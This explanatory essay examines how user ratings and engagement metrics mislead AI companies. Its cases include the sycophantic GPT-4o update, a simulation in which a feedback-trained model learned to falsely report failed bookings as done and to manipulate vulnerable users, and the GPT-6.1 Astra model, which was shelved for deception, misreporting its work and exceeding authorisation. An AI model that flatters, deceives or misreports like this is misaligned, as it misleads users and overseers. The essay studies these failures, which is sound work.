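Unlike paid raters, end users bear the consequences of the answers they judge. Companies collect their reactions inside the product through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, side-by-side choices between two answers, and A/B tests. A/B tests can also measure how people use the product, so they cover people who never press a button.

An A/B test can show that a new version caused a change in people's reactions, because the company assigns versions to people at random. But it compares the versions only on the reactions the company measures, so it misses errors that nobody notices.

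### Who clicks, and when

Few users press the feedback buttons. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) explains that those who do are usually reacting to something that broke and, far less often, to something that delighted them. It cites one deployed system where a simple count of the feedback put quality at 34%, while an estimate corrected for selection bias put it at 83%.

Clicking habits alone can produce a gap that large. Suppose a system gives 10,000 answers, 8,300 good and 1,700 bad. If users rate 1% of the good answers and 9.5% of the bad ones, the company receives 83 thumbs-up and about 162 thumbs-down, so only 34% of its feedback is positive. The paper's remedy is to sort interactions into similar groups, estimate quality within each group, and average the estimates, weighted by each group's true share of traffic. This can correct for some groups clicking more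 than others, but it can't reveal errors that nobody noticed.

Even programmers, who often find out quickly whether an answer works, make little use of feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for programmers through about 36,000 turns of conversation. The buttons produced far less data than the wording of users' messages. About 72 turns (0.2%) were extremely negative, while about 11 (0.03%) were extremely positive. One likely reason is that people have to write again to get a bad answer fixed, but not after a good one.

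A thumbs-down is therefore fairly good evidence that something went wrong, as OpenAI also says, but a thumbs-up is much weaker evidence that an answer was right. If an assistant gives 100 false answers in a day, users might notice 10 at once, perhaps because a program won't run, discover another 30 over the following month, and never discover the other 60. Unless people go back to old conversations to press a button, the company's data will show at most 10 of the 100 errors.

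Users also give feedback in their follow-up messages, for example when they explain that they meant a different edition of a book. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for such reactions in two large collections of conversations. They tested whether a model improves more when it learns what the user objected to than when it learns only that the user was unhappy. It did on a test of short questions, but not on one with longer, more complex questions.

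Part of the difficulty may lie in how researchers measure improvement. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models consistently improved their answers more when they had a user's comment. But an AI judge often rated an answer with general changes of style above the corrected one. Users can evidently give a company information that an AI judge would miss, at least about problems they have noticed, and a company that relies on AI judges may discard it.

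### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published two explanations of why its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, was so sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the events in a New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, for which the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

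According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as another reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give them 0.4 and 0.7. If clicks have a weight of w and the primary signal has the remaining 1 − w, the frank answer's lead is

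0.1 × (1 − w) − 0.3 × w = 0.1 − 0.4w

The frank answer scores higher as long as clicks make up less than a quarter of the total score. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal still favours the frank answer.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. The new version generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results, and it released the update.

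Employees told the newspaper that engineers had made many versions of the update and that the company ran A/B tests on the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that users preferred answers from a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, a measure the company had come to treat as important. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in extravagant language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

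OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

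The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. If the employees are right about the Slack channel, some staff had already identified the problem by name. Both accounts could be true if those discussions never became part of the formal results. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, so testing for it was possible.

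The accounts also differ on the cause. OpenAI described a combination of changes, whereas Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams blamed one mistake, giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. The rollback did not bring back a frank assistant either. OpenAI called the restored version more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to their report, those updates included the restored version, called GG, which OpenAI kept because it was better at maths, science and coding than its predecessors.

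### Why users approved of the update and then complained

ChatGPT users preferred HH in the A/B test, but days later users complained about it so much that OpenAI withdrew it. A larger test would probably have given the same result with more precision. OpenAI didn't say how many people took part, but its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at 500 million. A test on 0.1% of them would have included half a million people, enough to make chance an unlikely explanation for any sizeable difference. OpenAI had also trained HH partly on users' approval, so it isn't surprising that users approved of it.

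In that first statement, OpenAI blamed its focus on short-term feedback and said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help with harms that build up slowly, but users objected to HH within hours or days. People also don't reliably come to dislike flattery over time. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt increasingly understood by a sycophantic chatbot.

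The users who complained may not have been the ones whose approval won the test. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's "most vocal users" hated HH. An A/B test averages everyone's reactions, whereas a small share of users is enough to cause a public outcry. If one user in 10,000 is annoyed enough to post about an update, a test on 100,000 people includes ten of them, too few to affect the averages much, but a release to 500 million people includes 50,000. Most users could have gone on liking HH. Consistent with this, when OpenAI introduced the less validating GPT-5 in August, some users complained that it was colder.

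Flattery is also hard to recognise within a single conversation. Someone whose business plan gets a warm reception can't tell whether every plan does. After the release, people could compare their experiences in public and see that ChatGPT was calling many of them geniuses. The user with the soggy cereal café asked a question with an obvious right answer, so anyone could see that the reply was flattery. People in an A/B test usually don't know that they have a new version, so they have little reason to test it this way.

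The speed of the complaints suggests that they came from different people than the ratings did, that people recognised the flattery only when they could compare replies, or both. OpenAI has given no figures that would confirm either explanation. If different people complained, the company has to decide whose reaction should count, but if users hadn't recognised the flattery, showing them how the assistant answered other people might change their ratings.

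On either explanation, OpenAI may have recorded users' approval quite accurately, but it mistakenly treated that approval as evidence that the answers were good. Public complaints corrected the mistake because the update's fault was easy to see and mock. An update that doubled the number of invented citations might have passed the same A/B test without causing an uproar.

Some of the earliest signs of trouble looked like success. In March, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If these people had used the feedback buttons instead, they would have clicked thumbs-up.

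### Training on users' approval alone

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when a company trains a model almost entirely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had been through safety training, and had AI models play its users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the simulated users' ratings. Because users rate one conversation at a time instead of comparing two, the researchers used a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each conversation.

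In one setting, a user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give negative feedback when they heard about the error. The model learned to claim the booking had succeeded, or to question whether the trip was a good idea. In other settings, it learned to agree strongly with any political view and to encourage plans that would harm the user. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, and mixing in safety data did little to prevent them.

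The researchers then made only 2% of users in one setting easy to manipulate. The model learned to target those users and behave properly with the rest. This targeting can raise average approval. If, for example, encouraging a bad plan gains one point of approval from a vulnerable user and loses one from anybody else, doing it to everyone changes the average by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, but doing it only to vulnerable users raises the average by 0.02. An A/B test that compared average approval would show a slight improvement. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than they had before training.

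The simulation made manipulation easier than it would be in practice. The researchers designed the users' reactions and acknowledge that these don't represent real feedback in every setting. The descriptions of vulnerable users also contained hints that they were gullible, which the model could learn from. Companies combine thumbs ratings with other signals, one of which had limited GPT-4o's sycophancy before the April update. The study therefore can't show how often commercial assistants learn to deceive people. But as in the booking example, real users often can't see what an assistant has done on their behalf, so they may reward a pleasant report whether or not it is true.

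### How users rate conversations that may mislead them

Anthropic has examined ratings from real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would leave the user believing false things, making moral judgments that weren't really their own, or acting against their own values. An AI model graded the severity of each case.

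Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Claude seldom made up the false belief and more often validated what the user already thought, or gave precise answers about things nobody could know precisely, such as another person's feelings.

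To see how users felt about such conversations, the researchers examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three kinds of risk, conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up than average, but those who appeared to have acted against their values gave far fewer. Many in the second group had realised what had happened, such as people who sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once. So users do give lower ratings when they discover the harm in time to rate the conversation.

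But users rated whole conversations, so the data can't show which part they liked or how they would have rated a franker reply. Someone who came for comfort may have pressed thumbs-up out of gratitude for it. The pattern held across all subject areas, so it's unlikely that people simply rate talk about relationships more generously than talk about code.

Changes in who gives feedback can also distort trends. Conversations with disempowerment potential made up a growing share of the rated data over the year, especially from about June 2025. Claude may have become more likely to mislead people, but the researchers note other possible explanations. For example, as models improve, fewer users may press thumbs-down over basic failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

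Users' liking for such conversations does not necessarily carry over directly into a trained model. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts meant to invite disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to select among them. This did not make disempowering replies much more or less common. The reward model did not select against these replies, but it also lacked the strong preference for them that one trained only on users' clicks might have learned.

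### Blocking a launch despite good ratings

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the A/B test looked good. The company also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its staff's impressions, and in some cases let volunteers try a new version and comment on it before release. Volunteers who know they are testing something new may look for faults that people in an A/B test would miss.

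In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, because of how the model behaved. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on keeping to what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also found what it considered high levels of deception.

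The decision probably had a commercial cost. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) had described GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reported that the cancelled model was expected to be considerably better, especially at handling tasks without human help.

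User feedback would probably often miss a model that misreports its own work. People who hand a task to an AI agent, a system that carries out steps on a computer, often see little more than its summary. Like the simulated users whose bookings had failed, many would give a thumbs-up to a confident report of work that hadn't happened. Researchers are more likely to find this fault with tests that let them compare the report with what the agent did.

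But the cancellation only partly tests OpenAI's promise. The concerns came from internal testing, and nothing in the reports suggests that users had tried the model in an A/B test and liked it, whereas in April 2025 OpenAI would have had to overrule its users' approval. The company also had other reasons to be careful. IANS notes that OpenAI had disclosed cases of its agents accessing US and Australian government websites in ways it hadn't intended, although the reports don't establish that GPT-6.1 Astra was involved.

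OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a process in which the company checks, during internal use and before public release, whether a model behaves as intended. This makes the company less dependent on users noticing faults, but it works only for faults that the company tests for and takes seriously enough to delay a product. None of the faults Jain named was an ordinary factual error, so it is still unclear whether a moderate rise in wrong dates or invented citations would stop a launch that users' ratings favoured.

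## Engagement as a measure of what users value

Most people in an A/B test never rate an answer, so companies also compare how much each group uses the product. In April 2025, such a comparison favoured HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon had to withdraw. Use is still worth measuring, but different measures of use capture different things.

### What use can and cannot register

Daily active users is the number of different people who use a product on a given day. The return rate is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a week. Time spent is how long they use the product.

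Suppose a woman asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet formula. If the first answer works, she leaves after a minute. If a worse assistant needs five attempts, she stays for fifteen minutes, so the worse assistant scores higher on time spent. She counts as one active user either way. The return rate might eventually differ between the two assistants, because the tedium could put her off, but she might also come back the next morning because the formula still doesn't work. And if the formula adds up the wrong column without showing an error, none of these figures changes until she notices.

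The argument for measuring use is that people can say anything in a survey, but coming back to a product takes time they could spend elsewhere. Someone who returns every week for a year presumably gets something out of it. According to OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them.

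Return rates can reflect errors that ratings miss. In the earlier example of 100 false answers, feedback buttons record at most the 10 that users notice immediately. A monthly return rate could also reflect the 30 that they discover later, since people who feel let down may use the assistant less. But a test has to run long enough for users to discover the errors and change how often they return. Meta's tests of its AI characters lasted seven days, and a test of that length would end before users discovered most of the 30.

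### When more use means less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can see only what they do. Such a platform can make the same mistake as a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps, though some of the guests who emptied it were hoping it would go away.

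In the model, a user looks at items one after another, such as posts or videos. Each item is worth v on average to the user's reflective side, and looking at it takes time worth W. After each item, the user still wants more with probability q. The item also has a probability p of triggering an impulse to take the next one, whether or not the user still wants it. Kleinberg and colleagues call p "moreishness".

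The user wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, then looks at another p/(1 − p) on impulse. Those extra items bring no benefit and still use up time, so

Session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to some invented cases, with W = 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
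| Holds the user's interest longer | 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder still to put down | 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Takes longer to get to the point | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |

Two of the changes double the session from two items to four. One doubles the value to the user and the other halves it, but a company that sees only session length can't tell which change it has made. If the company keeps making the content harder to put down, sessions lengthen until the visit is worth nothing to the user. Past that point the user's reflective side decides not to visit at all, and the company sees one of its heaviest users suddenly drop from six items to none.

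Engagement can also mislead when users have perfect self-control. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when the content with the longest sessions is worse for users than the best available content, it must either do more to make them crave another item or keep them interested for longer with less value per item. Their example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where a short series would have been enough. An assistant that spreads an answer over five replies lengthens the session in the same way.

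They also proved that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, the content that maximises engagement is close to the best for users. Content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable, in which case use and value rise together up to a point. Under these formulas, how far a company can trust engagement depends on its content, so it has reason to find out what kind it has.

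One way to test whether engagement reflects what users value is to count visitors as well as minutes. If people differ in what else they could be doing, content that is harder to stop consuming makes those who come stay longer but keeps others away. That supports OpenAI's stated preference for tracking whether users return over how long they stay. A company can also ask people how long they meant to stay and compare that with how long they did, or add a suggested break and see how many leave when they reach it.

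Assistants can also have features that keep users coming back for more. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 to reduce teasers in its replies, such as "You'll never believe…". OpenAI didn't explain why the model wrote them, but a teaser encourages the user to send another message whether or not they need to.

In the model, counting visitors works because people are assumed to estimate correctly what a visit is worth to them. This assumption fails when users don't notice errors. Suppose a user thinks each answer is worth 3, with q = 0.5 and p = 0, and so expects to gain 4 from a visit. If unnoticed errors reduce the true value of an answer to 0.5, each visit leaves the user worse off by 1. The user keeps coming back, and their return rate and session length look healthy. It is therefore easier for a company to detect overuse that users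 regret than trust that they would regret if they knew about the errors.

### What an audit of Twitter found

Social media companies ranked content by engagement long before AI assistants existed. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of reaction to each tweet, such as replying, retweeting or staying on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested whether people wanted the tweets this method selected.

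In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Because the recent tweets all came from accounts the person had chosen to follow, the comparison separates the algorithm's effect from the effect of that choice.

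The researchers expressed the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the answers normally varied among the recent tweets.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with recent ones |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanted to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

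People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, so engagement carried some information about what they wanted. On politics, however, they preferred the plain list of recent tweets. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. A team that looked only at time spent would have judged the algorithm a clear success and missed that users were less happy with the political tweets it chose.

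Milli and colleagues expected the algorithm to make readers happier and less angry, because companies test for whatever brings people back. Readers did feel happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier (+0.27), sadder and more anxious. Strong feelings of any kind seem to go with engagement.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by what the person had said they wanted, and kept the top ten. This selection contained less anger than the algorithm's and left readers happier. It was also less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents hardly fell. People who consider what they want to read can still choose content that agrees with them, as many people do when they rate assistants.

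The audit's participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The audit covered only one moment, so it can't show how the algorithm affects people over years. It also didn't measure whether the tweets were true, which readers would have found harder to judge than whether a tweet had annoyed them.

### What happens to work that the metric misses

A metric also affects how employees divide their time. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic account of this. When an employer can measure some of an employee's tasks better than others, rewarding the measured results draws effort away from the other tasks.

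Suppose a team working on an assistant has ten units of effort to divide between speed and accuracy. Each unit spent on speed raises the company's engagement metric by 0.9, and each unit spent on accuracy raises it by 0.4, because users notice speed more readily than accuracy. But the value users get rises by 1 for each unit spent on speed and by 2 for each unit spent on accuracy.

| How the team spends its effort | Change in the metric | Gain to users |
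|---|---|---|
| All on speed | 9 | 10 |
| Half on each | 6.5 | 15 |
| All on accuracy | 4 | 20 |

A team that wants to maximize the metric puts all its effort into speed, and users get half the benefit they could have had. The metric rises with accuracy as well as speed, and users do benefit from the team's work. They lose out only because the metric gives accuracy too little weight relative to speed and the team has limited effort.

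Real teams rarely put everything into one task, because the easy improvements run out. If gains grow with the square root of effort, the team does best on the metric by spending about 8.4 units on speed and 1.6 on accuracy. Users would do best with 2 units on speed and 8 on accuracy, so they get about 77% of the value they could have had. This loss is smaller but easier to overlook, because the team can show real work on accuracy.

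One remedy is to measure accuracy directly. In the original example, an accuracy test that added more than 0.5 to the team's score for each unit of accuracy work would lead the team to favor that work. Holmstrom and Milgrom are better known for another remedy, rewarding the measured task less. They used their theory to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. By the same reasoning, a company might do better if fewer promotions and launches depended on daily active users, even if it counted those users perfectly.

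### Why OpenAI withdrew its router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT. For each question, the router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering and can take minutes. Soon after the launch, Sam Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers.

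On 11 December 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced that ChatGPT would stop switching models automatically for free users and those on Go, the cheapest subscription. They would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they picked the reasoning model from a menu. OpenAI said the change was "to maximize choice". WIRED reported a different reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router, which did the switching, had reduced daily active users because people had to wait. OpenAI told WIRED that feedback showed free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience.

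Users may simply prefer speed. That would be sensible for most everyday questions, such as a request for a synonym, where a reasoning model has little to add. Even people who select a reasoning model seem to dislike long waits. In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and it made another small cut in February after more testing. The French study of compar:IA allows a rough estimate of this effect. If its pattern held for longer waits, doubling the wait six times, from two seconds to just over two minutes, would make people about 8 percentage points less likely to ask a second question.

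Another possibility is that users would have thought the wait worthwhile if they could have seen how it improved their answers. Suppose that out of 100 daily users, the router gives 7 a slow answer. Three of them avoid an error that the fast model would have made, but the wait stops one of the 7 from coming back the next day. The three who benefited never see the wrong answer they would have got. The company sees its daily users fall from 100 to 99 and sees no benefit from the slow answers.

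Fewer than 1% of free users chose reasoning for themselves, but this is weak evidence of what they value because, as The Decoder points out, most people don't know that the models differ. People equipped to judge answers do seem to value the slower ones. OpenAI reported that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro, which could take several minutes to answer, to the quicker o3 in every category it tested. But the reviewers' job was to assess answers, so they may have been more patient than someone asking what to cook tonight.

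OpenAI may also have wanted to save money. Reasoning models cost more to run, and the company kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers, who pay more. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* took this view and suggested that OpenAI was counting on many free users not checking which model they had. But the difference between the plans also fits the other explanations, because people who pay for an assistant may ask harder questions or use it for work where mistakes get noticed.

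OpenAI's next changes don't settle the matter. In August 2026 it removed the limit on text chats for free users, gave free and Go users a "Think" button, and switched the default model to GPT-5.6 Luna. The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* reports that GPT-5.6 Luna makes 62% fewer factual errors than the model it replaced. In October, the OpenAI release notes announced a move to GPT-6 Luna for free and Go users, although OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from late that month, still named GPT-5.6 Luna as their default. According to both documents, free and Go users could get longer thinking only by asking for it. The Business plan, by contrast, had a setting that let ChatGPT decide when to think longer.

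Free users can now send as many messages as they like, but ChatGPT still doesn't decide for them when a question needs more thought. Cost may not be the only obstacle, since cheaper models haven't brought automatic reasoning back. But a long answer still costs more than a short one from the same model, and the difference adds up across hundreds of millions of people. The improvement in Luna is also evidence against the most pessimistic view of engagement metrics. OpenAI made its free default much more accurate and advertised the improvement, even though the number of daily active users may be a poor measure of accuracy. It could do this without making anyone wait, which avoided the conflict the router had created.

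GPT-6 may ease that conflict further, because it can start answering while it is still thinking and add to the answer later. If people stay when the first words arrive immediately, impatience was probably most of the problem. But a reader who gets what they wanted from the opening lines may leave before a correction appears.

All of these explanations may be partly right. The evidence for the fall in users is one unnamed source, who gave no figure in the published accounts. Even an exact figure would not show how much of the fall came from a dislike of waiting and how much from a failure to notice better answers. A company could separate the two by giving one group quick answers at once, a second group the same quick answers after a delay, and a third group reasoned answers after the same delay. The gap between the first two groups would measure impatience, and the gap between the last two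 would measure how much of the improvement people noticed. To learn what users would want if they knew which answers were wrong, the company would also have to tell some of them afterwards.

The Decoder also describes an "Answer now" button that cuts the model's thinking short, and argues that it makes sense only as a way to increase engagement. This seems too harsh, since someone with a simple question loses nothing by pressing it. But users can see how long they are waiting and can't see how much less reliable the answer becomes if they press the button. Showing them both would give OpenAI much better evidence of what people want.

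### What an extra minute is worth to the company

OpenAI says it tracks whether users return, not how much time they spend. This is consistent with the reports about HH and the router, which both concern daily use. Daily return is still an odd target for a product that should let people finish what they came to do, because someone who needs help with a contract twice a year gains nothing from opening ChatGPT every morning.

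How much a company wants extra use depends partly on how it earns money. A flat subscription brings in the same amount regardless of use, so each extra reply only adds to the company's costs. Under a usage fee each reply brings in revenue, and under advertising it is another chance to show an ad. The table gives invented figures, in US cents, for a quick reply that costs the company 0.2 to produce and a reasoned reply that costs 2.

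| How the company earns money | Profit on a quick reply | Profit on a reasoned reply |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | −0.2 | −2 |
| Usage fee of 2.5 times the cost | +0.3 | +3 |
| Advertising worth 0.4 per reply | +0.2 | −1.6 |

With these figures, a company that charges for use earns most from long reasoning, even when the customer didn't need it, though customers who see the bill have a reason to object. A company that lives on advertising earns most from many quick replies. The user would have to come back for nine more of them to cover the extra 1.8 cents that a reasoned reply costs. A subscription company loses money on every reply in the short run, but it would recover the 1.8 cents if the better answer made a $20 renewal 0.09 percentage points more likely. Of the three, it has the least reason to prolong a conversation and the most reason to satisfy the customer.

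OpenAI now uses all of these methods. Subscribers to its consumer plans pay a monthly fee, some can buy credits once they have used up their allowance, and developers pay for what they use. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads on logged-in American adults with free or Go accounts, but not on those with more expensive plans. The company says it generates answers independently of advertising and labels the ads clearly. During the test, it showed no ads in chats on sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics, so an extra minute spent in those chats earned it no advertising money directly.

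A company can fully keep a promise like that and still come under pressure from advertising. Even if no advertiser influences an answer, the company may prefer the version of a model that people talk to for longer. Removing the limit on free chats would have looked like a pure expense before the ads arrived, but with ads it may pay for itself. The Next Web, however, interprets the decision as an attempt to keep users from leaving for rivals, which would be reason enough without ads.

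Advertising did not create OpenAI's interest in daily use either. ChatGPT carried no ads when the company released HH or when it withdrew the router. Free users who come back often may later subscribe, so a company that sells subscriptions also has reason to count them.

Subscriptions bring a company's interests closest to those of its users, but in the example the company recovers the cost of the reasoned reply only if customers notice that it was better. Customers who don't notice may cancel because of the wait.

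## Accuracy as a quality that buyers cannot observe

Customers who can't tell that one company's answers are more accurate have no reason to pay more for them or to leave a less accurate rival. This casts doubt on the last premise of the market argument, that rivals take customers from companies that neglect accuracy. For decades, economists have studied markets in which buyers can't judge quality, mostly using used cars, mechanics and doctors as examples. They have found conditions under which sellers serve buyers well anyway.

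### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists classify goods by when buyers can judge their quality. Buyers can judge a search good, such as clothes, by inspecting it before they pay, but they can judge an experience good, such as wine, only by consuming it. Phillip Nelson drew this distinction in 1970. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, such as car repairs, which buyers can't fully judge even after buying them.

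*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) notes that economists use the term "credence goods" in two ways. In some cases, buyers don't know what they need but can tell whether what they bought worked. For example, a driver can tell that their car starts again, but not whether it needed all the new parts. In other cases, buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it, as with tuna from boats that avoid harming dolphins.

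An AI assistant supplies all of these kinds of goods, depending on the request.

| Request | How the user finds out whether the answer is good | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten an email | By reading it before sending | Search |
| Write a program | By running it | Mostly experience |
| Recommend a restaurant | By eating there | Experience |
| Explain a symptom | Often never, since many ailments pass anyway | Credence |
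| Say when a treaty took effect | Only by looking it up | Credence |

Whether users notice an error also depends on what they know. A historian may spot the wrong date for a treaty, but a program that runs can contain a security flaw that its owner never discovers. Medical answers are hard for most people to judge. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) reports a study whose participants couldn't tell doctors' answers from AI-generated ones. They rated the accurate AI answers highest, but they rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'.

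Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that information is hard to sell because buyers can't know what it is worth until they have it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. AI companies get around this by selling access in advance, often after a free trial, but a trial only helps people who can judge the answers they get. In Arrow's account, buyers learn what the information is worth when they receive it, but someone who receives a false date may never find out that it is wrong.

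### How careless services can drive out accurate ones

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) showed that a market can fail when sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Suppose the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Each owner values their car at its quality, and buyers value it at one and a half times that. At a price of 1, only owners of cars worth 1 or less to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so they refuse to pay 1. The same thing happens at any other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

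The same reasoning applies to AI services. Suppose an accurate service costs 8 to provide and is worth 12 to a customer, while a careless one costs 3 and is worth 5. Customers who could tell them apart would choose the accurate service, which creates a gain of 4 compared with 2 for the careless one. If they can't, they will pay only the average value. When a share s of services are accurate, that is

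12s + 5(1 − s) = 5 + 7s

| Share of accurate services | Price | Profit of an accurate service | Profit of a careless service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.6 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| 60% | 9.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| 43% (3/7) | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| 30% | 7.1 | −0.9 | 4.1 |
| 0% | 5 | None left | 2 |

Once the share of accurate services falls below 3/7, they lose money and leave. Each departure lowers the average quality and therefore the price, until only careless services remain. The market survives, unlike Akerlof's, but customers get the worse service even though they were willing to pay for the better one.

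Even a share above 3/7 can still fall, because an AI company can choose how much to spend on accuracy, whereas a used car's quality is fixed and its owner decides only whether to sell. A company that becomes careless saves 5, while the price falls by only 0.07 if it is one of 100 equal companies, or by 1.75 if it is one of four. Akerlof noted that in such markets the reward for good quality goes mainly to sellers as a group, so each seller is tempted to let the others provide that quality.

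The example assumes that companies know how accurate their services are. A company can estimate its error rate from its own tests, even though it doesn't know which of its answers are wrong, but few customers could do the same.

### Conditions that keep sellers honest

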